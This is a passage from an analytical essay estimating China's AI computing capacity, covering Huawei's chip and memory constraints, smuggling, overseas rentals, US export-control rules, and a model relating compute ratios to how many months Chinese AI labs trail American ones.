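| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
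|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By Epoch AI's count, the world's leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China had access to roughly a seventh as many. The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, so the true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction.

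ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. Nick Corvino calculated that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and serve its users, including a training cluster of about 128,000. He assumed that 20% of the country's chips are working at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as the first method. The match adds limited support, because the 20% comes from conversations and common guesses. At 30%, the same demand would imply 1.9 million.

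A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the first article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It equals only about 800,000 if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was second with 70,500 H100-equivalents, and Cambricon was third with about 44,000.

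Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so Nvidia's chips would have roughly 25 times as much computing power in total.

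The chips are weaker partly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, needs several passes with older machines to print the finest features. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million.

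SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips work, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This share is called the yield, and it falls quickly as chips get larger, because a single defect can ruin one. If defects land at random:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

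Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70% of the 137 mm² chips made for a Huawei phone work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² AI chips would work. This is probably why Huawei built its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from pieces of silicon measuring about 400 mm², down from about 665 mm² in the previous chip. Under the same assumptions, that change would raise the share of pieces that work from 18% to 35%.

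Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, which is more optimistic about Chinese production than most, conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making the Ascend chips in its baseline forecast would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. Huawei is also building its own factories.

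The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has worked around it:

| Ascend chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

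The last column is converted from each chip's peak speed. Only about a seventh of Huawei's 2026 compute relies on Chinese HBM, while a little over two-fifths relies on foreign HBM, most of which Huawei won't be able to replace easily. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, just before new US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

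After that, Huawei depends on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, compared with close to 100 million for Nvidia.

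Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia even with twenty times as many memory wafers, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its overall lead in compute is nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 its lead in HBM falls to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the overall lead is about 100 to 1.

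The 2028 figure is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR that don't use HBM. Huawei's published plans include no more chips without HBM through 2029, but the company could change them if memory stays scarce. Epoch AI also estimated two extreme cases. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents that year. If Chinese memory production instead grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Even 18 million is less than Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

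### Why estimates of Huawei's share differ

IFP estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of US production, and Epoch AI estimates it at just under 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic gives 4% of Nvidia's for 2026 and 2% for 2027. All of these are shares of one year's production. People sometimes misquote IFP's figure as a share of American computing capacity, which also includes chips from earlier years.

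IFP counted all American AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's, while Epoch AI counted only Nvidia's. This explains little of the difference, because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei would still be 3.4% of IFP's total for American production, which is about 26 million H100-equivalents.

IFP and Epoch AI disagree mainly about Huawei. IFP relied on 2025 forecasts of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (about 235,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents), which covered the older Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's later estimate includes more than a million of the newer 950s, most of which use the slower memory. Huawei found a way to make more chips than IFP's sources expected, but much of the increase is in chips that suit only some kinds of work.

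Anthropic's lower figure for 2027 is plausible, because Huawei will have used up its stockpile by then while Nvidia keeps growing. Huawei could do better if CXMT expands faster than expected or more memory is smuggled in, though Epoch AI's highest estimate for 2026 is 6%.

Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total bandwidth of the chips it produces would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the equivalent percentages for arithmetic. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write an answer. Reinforcement learning needs many answers, so the arithmetic figures may understate how useful Huawei's chips are for training as well as for serving customers.

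### What the chips can do, and what electricity adds

Peak speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei has had more success serving models to users. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving a small, fast model is much easier than training a large one, which requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. But serving users on Huawei chips frees more of DeepSeek's Nvidia capacity for training.

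Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship a system that links 8,192 Ascend chips, while an Nvidia rack links 72. The two systems aren't directly comparable, because any chip in the Nvidia rack can reach any other at full speed, but data crossing Huawei's system may have to pass through several congested links. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well its larger network works.

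Linking so many inefficient chips takes a lot of electricity, which China has. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts Chinese generating capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total, and reports that China added 370 gigawatts in 2024. Most of that addition was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum. The essay also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will face a 47-gigawatt shortfall by 2028.

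Cheap power makes the inefficiency of Huawei's chips easier to tolerate. IFP reports that the best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computation per watt as Huawei's large 910C systems. At that rate, a gigawatt of Huawei computing equipment would supply a little under half a million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would need about 2 gigawatts. China could easily power several times as many chips. But extra electricity doesn't produce memory or improve SMIC's yield, so it can't make up for the chips Huawei can't build. China's extra electricity would matter much more if China could import chips freely or if American developers ran short of power.

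### What China has been allowed to buy

Until recently, most of the AI chips in China were American. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, the year in which Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's figures, which draw on Epoch AI's data, show what Chinese buyers got under each version of the US rules:

| Period | Main chips | Approximate number | H100-equivalents |
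|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at communicating with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections between chips. Washington closed this loophole a year later by restricting arithmetic speed much more tightly. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth.

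According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users. If so, the 1.5 million H20s in China are equivalent to far more than the table's 224,000 H100s for that purpose. American rules aimed at limiting training left Chinese companies fairly well supplied with chips for serving models.

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, by Becher, recounts that the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. By October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20. Nvidia had meanwhile proposed selling China the B30A, with half the performance of its best chip, the B300, at about half the price. In November 2025, President Trump refused to allow B30A sales, but the following month he approved sales of the older H200. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that the H200 is almost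 six times as powerful as the H20, and that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

Very few H200s arrived in China. In July 2026 the US official in charge of export controls told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was approving imports case by case. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

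Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping chips from the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in its third quarter. At mid-2025 prices of $40,000 to $55,000 each, that sum would buy about 50,000 H200s, less than 2% of ChinaTalk's total. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still banned, China has almost no legal supply of new advanced Nvidia chips as of December 2026.

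### Smuggling

China has acquired about as much compute from smuggled chips as from legal imports, if ChinaTalk's central estimates are right. This is possible because smugglers bring in the best chips, while legal buyers mostly got deliberately weakened ones. ChinaTalk takes its figure for 2024 from CNAS, a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally that year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000.

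For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time picking random values for uncertain quantities such as the number of undetected shipments. The median was 312,000 H100-equivalents, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Since one case raised the estimate by 30%, it could easily still be far too low, though the range of 176,000 to 565,000 allows for some of that.

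Smuggled chips are also less useful than legal ones because Nvidia won't repair them. This matters in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, where parts fail constantly. According to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

Smuggling has also helped Huawei directly. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. IFP cites a figure of 2.9 million dies, and notes that as of October 2025, every published teardown of Huawei's AI chips had found TSMC processors and Korean memory. The Chinese-made total in ChinaTalk's table therefore includes a lot of foreign-made processors and memory, so it is a poor guide to what China could make alone.

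### Renting chips abroad

Renting from cloud companies is the largest of ChinaTalk's four channels and among the hardest to measure, because the companies don't disclose how much of their compute Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk estimated the total from reports about known sites, plus an allowance for unknown ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle provides for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. These sites have some of Nvidia's newest chips, which no Chinese lab could legally import.

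The delay in sending data between countries probably wouldn't stop Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. In a training run, the chips exchange data mostly with each other, inside one site, and the developer could be on another continent. The reader who cited the official figure also disputed ChinaTalk's argument, and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Those limits would restrict some training data, but not most pretraining data.

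Renting was legal for years because export controls covered where chips went, not who used them over the internet. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and members of Congress proposed a Remote Access Security Act. Neither had closed this gap when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule in November 2026. BIS says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

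Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and chips already abroad if their owner later changes their use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

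The rule's threshold is low, at about 760 H100s per data centre. The rule measures compute by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation, which gives about 15,800 for an H100, and the limit is 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. To keep a million H100-equivalents under the limit, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 unconnected sites, which would make a large training run impossible.

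The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales in 2027, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If that is even roughly right, Chinese demand through third countries had become far larger than the legal trade with China.

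How much compute China loses depends on how many licenses Washington grants and how well it enforces the rule. Its recent enforcement record is mixed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused that investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export control bureau. The department finally added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its list of restricted buyers on November 23, 2026.

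### How far policy moves the total

IFP estimated in 2025 how different export policies would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It counted only chips produced in 2026, and did not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Policy | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| B30A sales, low demand | 3.3 to 4.0 |
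| B30A sales, medium demand | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| B30A and similar chips from all US companies, high demand | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 |

The first two rows show how sensitive the ratio is to smuggling. IFP expected American companies to design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, each equal to about 3.8 H100s, and assumed that three-quarters of that, or 5.17 million, would stay with US buyers. China's own production was only 167,000, so the ratio is 31. If smugglers bring in another 276,000, China's total rises to 443,000 and the ratio falls below 12. It falls so far because smuggling more than doubles China's small supply while taking almost nothing from American buyers.

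The H200 range is wide partly because Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic and H200s can't. If American labs learn to use 4-bit arithmetic at scale, they will get more computing power from their chips and the ratio will rise. Even with no exports or smuggling, counting 4-bit arithmetic raises IFP's ratio from 21 to 49.

These scenarios assumed that Chinese companies would buy about as many chips as they wanted. IFP's lowest H200 scenario comes to roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in a year, some sixty times what Nvidia sold in its third quarter. IFP expected Beijing to restrict American chips only briefly or to a limited extent, since China couldn't meet demand without them, but Beijing turned away most of the H200s. The scenarios are a good guide to what sales could do, but approving the H200 has so far made little difference.

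The usual argument for selling chips to China is that it slows China's own chip industry. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys may replace one from Huawei, leaving Huawei less money to invest in better products. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious interest in selling, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Supporters of sales also want to keep China dependent on American compute so that Washington can threaten to cut it off.

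IFP replies that Huawei's sales are limited only by how many chips it can make, so Nvidia's chips would add to China's compute without replacing Huawei's. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei customers by telling state bodies and other companies what to buy. Huawei's memory shortage strongly supports the supply argument, at least until 2028.

But the argument for selling is stronger on software. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia improved its software by fixing faults that demanding customers exposed when they pushed its chips to their limits. A shortage of Nvidia chips could lead Chinese labs to help Huawei in the same way, and DeepSeek's work on serving V4.1 Flash may be an early example. Selling more Nvidia chips would probably slow this down.

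Beijing's refusal of imported chips complicates both sides' arguments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Chinese officials evidently agree with Huang that imports would hurt their chip industry, since they would otherwise have had little reason to refuse them. But if China can refuse the chips, the United States can't keep it dependent just by offering to sell them.

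On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group published longer-range projections that compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In one scenario, the Trump administration makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

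| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese production | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. ChinaTalk's figures suggest this is about the most enforcement could do, since smuggled and rented chips make up half of ChinaTalk's total. Doubling may overestimate the effect in 2027, because the United States can't take back chips that smugglers have already delivered.

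By 2030, China's own factories matter more. Strict enforcement raises the ratio only from 3 to 5 if Chinese production is strong, but from 5 to 17 if it is weak. Epoch AI's memory estimates fit the weak case better through 2028, so export policy should still have a large effect on the models that Chinese labs train in the next two years. Rhodium Group thinks US export policy will most likely fall between the two scenarios, which would put the 2027 ratio between 7 and 12.

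## How much compute each side's labs have, and what that implies in months

A lab can only train on chips it owns or rents, so a ratio between companies is more useful here than one between countries. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) compares the top five developers on each side. The American developers averaged 1.37 million B300-equivalents each and the Chinese developers averaged 130,000, a ratio of about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18.

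Epoch AI counts a B300 as 2.5 H100s, and IFP counts it as 3.8. At those rates, the average American developer in the study had 3.4 to 5.2 million H100-equivalents, and the average Chinese developer had 325,000 to 490,000.

### Why the ratio depends on what is counted

Pilz and Khan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 11 to 1 by where the chips are located and 8.1 to 1 by who uses them, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. If the American total were the same in both counts, the rented chips would add about 36% to the compute inside China. American companies also use foreign data centres, so this figure understates the addition. ChinaTalk's central estimates imply an addition of 56%.

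The ratio is only 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth, because Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's chips have a lot of bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. This ratio is more relevant to serving users and to reinforcement learning, while the higher ratios are a better guide for pretraining.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a national compute ratio of 9 to 1, but puts one leading American lab at only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, well below Pilz and Khan's interval. Part of the difference may be that Pilz and Khan averaged five companies on each side, and the ratio between any two companies can be far from the average.

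Cruder measures make the countries look much closer. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3 to 1, but this counts weak and strong chips equally. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and just over 24 in China. Those totals include ordinary data centres with few AI chips, so they mainly confirm that China isn't short of buildings or electricity.

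The Chinese total could also be too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That much power could run roughly 1 million H100s, or newer chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggled chips is 452,000. Using the higher figures instead would raise China's total by a fifth to a half.

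### The largest single sites

The biggest training runs usually take place at one site, and the American advantage is larger when single sites are compared. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for American sites, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour helped them tell which buildings were running.

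Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data center has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. If Horinger's next building opens in late December, as Epoch AI expects, the figure will return to 7%.

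Cottier and Bye searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger reached its current size in August 2026, and according to Epoch AI, a Google site had about the same compute in August 2024. China is therefore about two years behind the US in the size of its largest known sites. The gap is likely to grow, since Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion could have 3.7 million.

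Horinger could still support a large training run. Its chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, so at 30% utilisation they could do about 4 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. That is about a hundred times the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking and a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It is doubtful that Huawei's chips can achieve 30% utilisation in such a run, given that DeepSeek failed to train R2 on them.

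Another encouraging claim for China comes from Meituan, a food delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

### Turning a compute ratio into months

China's largest sites are two years behind while its AI models are only months behind, so hardware doesn't translate directly into capability. A simple way to model how the two might be related is to assume that capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

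Let *R* be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and let *E* be how much more a Chinese lab gets out of each unit of compute. The Chinese lab's effective compute is then *E*/*R* times the American lab's. Let *g* and *a* be the yearly growth rates of American compute and of method efficiency, expressed as natural logarithms, so that fourfold growth is ln 4. American effective compute grows by a factor of e^((g + a)L) over *L* years. The Chinese lab is *L* years behind if that growth exactly accounts for the difference between the two:

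e^((g + a)L) = R ÷ E

L = ln(R ÷ E) ÷ (g + a)

Suppose American compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so g + a is ln 12, or 2.48. If *R* is 10 and Chinese labs have no efficiency advantage (*E* = 1), the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 12, or 0.93 years (about 11 months).

The actual lag has averaged about seven months. Effective compute grows by a factor of 12^(7/12), or 4.3, in that time. *E* would therefore have to be 10 ÷ 4.3, or about 2.35, which means Chinese labs would need to get a little over twice as much from each chip as US labs do. With the December 2026 lag estimate of three to seven and a half months, *E* would be between 2.1 and 5.4.

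Because the lag depends on the logarithm of *R*, it grows slowly as the compute ratio rises. Each doubling of *R* adds ln 2 ÷ 2.48 years, or about 3.3 months, whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. A 24-month lag requires a ratio of 144 without an efficiency advantage, and almost 340 with *E* at 2.35. Errors in counting chips therefore have a limited effect on the predicted lag. Even the higher smuggling estimates would shorten it by only one or two months.

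For the lag to be 12 months, *R*/*E* must equal one year's growth in effective compute, which is a factor of 12 in this example. With *E* at 2.35, the compute ratio *R* would have to be about 28, nearly three times Pilz and Khan's central estimate.

The published ratios lead to quite different conclusions about Chinese efficiency:

| Estimate | R | Lag if E = 1 (months) | E needed for a seven-month lag |
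|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan, average of top five developers | 10 | 11.1 | 2.35 |
| Pilz and Khan, by user | 8.1 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| Pilz and Khan, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Dan Wang, national | 7 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| Parrack, lab to lab | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 12.7 | 3.3 |

If Parrack's lab-to-lab ratio is right, a 3.5-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about six months, which matches the actual lead. Wang's own estimates, in Freedom Frequency, of seven times the compute and a lead of six to nine months are also nearly consistent without any Chinese efficiency advantage. Pilz and Khan's ratio leaves a factor of about two unexplained, but labs that can learn from the leader's results could plausibly make up that difference.

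### The assumptions, and newer growth rates

This derivation assumes that only effective compute affects capability, that both sides devote the same share of their compute to building models, and that they wait equally long before release. None of these assumptions is quite true. For example, American labs have more customers to serve, so they may have a smaller share left for research. *E* includes any such difference, so it measures everything the chip count misses, not just clever engineering. Later sections examine how much of *E* comes from better methods and how much from following and copying American models.

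The formula assumes that American compute has grown steadily. It assumes nothing about Chinese growth, because a backward-looking lag depends only on how fast the American side reached its current level. The growth rates are also uncertain, and newer estimates for compute are mostly lower than fourfold a year. Fourfold matches recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year and the compute in newly sold chips only 2.5-fold.

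| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag at R = 10, E = 1 (months) | E needed for a seven-month lag | R needed for a 12-month lag with that E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11.1 | 2.35 | 28 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 12.1 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.7 | 3.1 | 23 |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 8.7 | 1.6 | 38 |

The table includes the last row because threefold growth in efficiency is only illustrative. Over this whole range, the ratio would have to rise to between 23 and 38 before the lag reached a year, a conclusion that is more reliable than any single value of *E*.

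### What would make the lag grow

If *R*, *E* and the growth rate stay the same, so does the lag, however large American data centres become. If both sides quadruple their compute every year, the American lead in chips keeps growing in absolute terms, but Chinese labs still reach each level of effective compute the same number of months late. An American gigawatt site therefore lengthens the lag only if Chinese compute grows more slowly than American compute.

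The lag can also grow because *E* falls. This could happen if Chinese labs lost access to American models or if American labs became better at keeping their methods secret. More compute might also help American labs here, since they can run more experiments. But experiments can't all run at once, and Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute would make research only about 1.9 times as fast.

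Slower progress on both sides would lengthen the lag, because the leader would take more months to cover the same distance. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year in both countries, a seven-month lag would grow to 8.6 months. A shortage of memory or money that slowed only the American side would have a different effect, because it would also reduce *R*.

Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster. If that reflected faster growth in effective compute, a compute ratio that gives a seven-month lag now would have given a lag of about 13 months before. This may partly explain why Chinese labs took so long to match GPT-4. However, the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a new training method could have raised scores in a way this formula doesn't capture well.

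### Testing the formula on individual models

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough test. We can get a prediction in ECI points by assuming that a twelvefold increase in effective compute is worth 14 points, since the American frontier has gained about 14 points a year.

GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ used by Kimi K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking came out three months later, by which time methods should have been 1.3 times as efficient. That leaves GPT-5 with twelve times as much effective compute, so it should have scored 14 points higher, but it scored five points higher. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, using Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025.

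| Models compared | Ratio of training compute | Predicted lead (points) | Actual lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 over Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet over DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4 over Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 | 25 | 2 |
| Grok 4 over GPT-5 | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking over DeepSeek-R1 | 1.05 | 5 | 6 |

The formula does badly at comparing models from different developers. Explaining the result for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking would require an *E* of about 5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 would require 6, and Grok 4 and K2 Thinking would require more than 50, which is implausible. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but that uncertainty doesn't account for the formula's error. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were three times too high, the formula would still predict a 19-point lead for Grok 4 over K2 Thinking.

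Grok 4 and GPT-5 are the most awkward comparison, because both are American. On compute alone, xAI should have had a comfortable lead, but OpenAI did better, apparently getting about eleven times as much from each operation. With a difference that large between two companies in the same country, *E* can't be a stable national characteristic. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods look good compared with OpenAI's and far better compared with xAI's.

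The last row is more encouraging. K2 Thinking used almost the same training compute as R1, which had come out more than nine months earlier. Better methods alone should have added about five points, and the actual gain was six. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, came out between the two and scored similarly to K2 Thinking. Leading Chinese labs improved in 2025 without much larger training runs, although some of the gain this calculation credits to better methods may have come from American models.

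The formula poorly predicts how one model will compare with another, but it is more useful for averages over many models and several years. The figure of 3.3 months per doubling is a rough rule, and the quality of a research team can easily matter more.

The gap in points can be converted in the same way. From R1 to Kimi K2.5, the best Chinese model was on average 5.5 points behind, which corresponds to an *R*/*E* of about 2.7. From K2.5 to K3, it was on average 9 points behind, which corresponds to an *R*/*E* of about 4.9. If the conversion is right, American labs nearly doubled their advantage in effective compute within about a year, but most of that change did not appear in the gap in months because American progress was faster.

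### The ratio in 2028

The ratio between the two countries' chip stocks should drift towards the ratio between the amounts they add. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to supply roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year, well above any estimate of the countries' present ratio. CFR expects Huawei to fall further behind in 2027 even if it makes 4 million chips that year. If China depended on Huawei alone, *R* would climb quickly. How far it climbs will depend mostly on how many foreign chips Chinese companies can still buy, smuggle or rent.

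In early 2026, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, probably three-quarters of them American. Adding three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output would give the United States about 32 million at the end of the year. China had 2.8 million by ChinaTalk's estimate, and Huawei's production and another 300,000 from smuggling would bring it to 4 million. This rough projection puts the ratio at 8 to 1, almost exactly Pilz and Khan's figure for compute counted by user.

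Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will ship close to 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Steady growth would mean about 48 million in 2027. If American buyers again get three-quarters of shipments, the United States will have about 143 million at the end of 2028. Huawei should add about 2 million over the two years. The table shows four cases for China's foreign supply. Its lag estimates start from a lag of seven months at a ratio of 8 and hold *E* constant.

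| Foreign supply in 2027 and 2028 | Chinese compute (million H100-equivalents) | R at end of 2028 | Lag, 12-fold yearly growth (months) | Lag, 7.5-fold yearly growth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling, and China loses all rented chips | 5 | 29 | 13 | 16 |
| Rentals stay at 1 million, smugglers get 2% of Nvidia's output | 9 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
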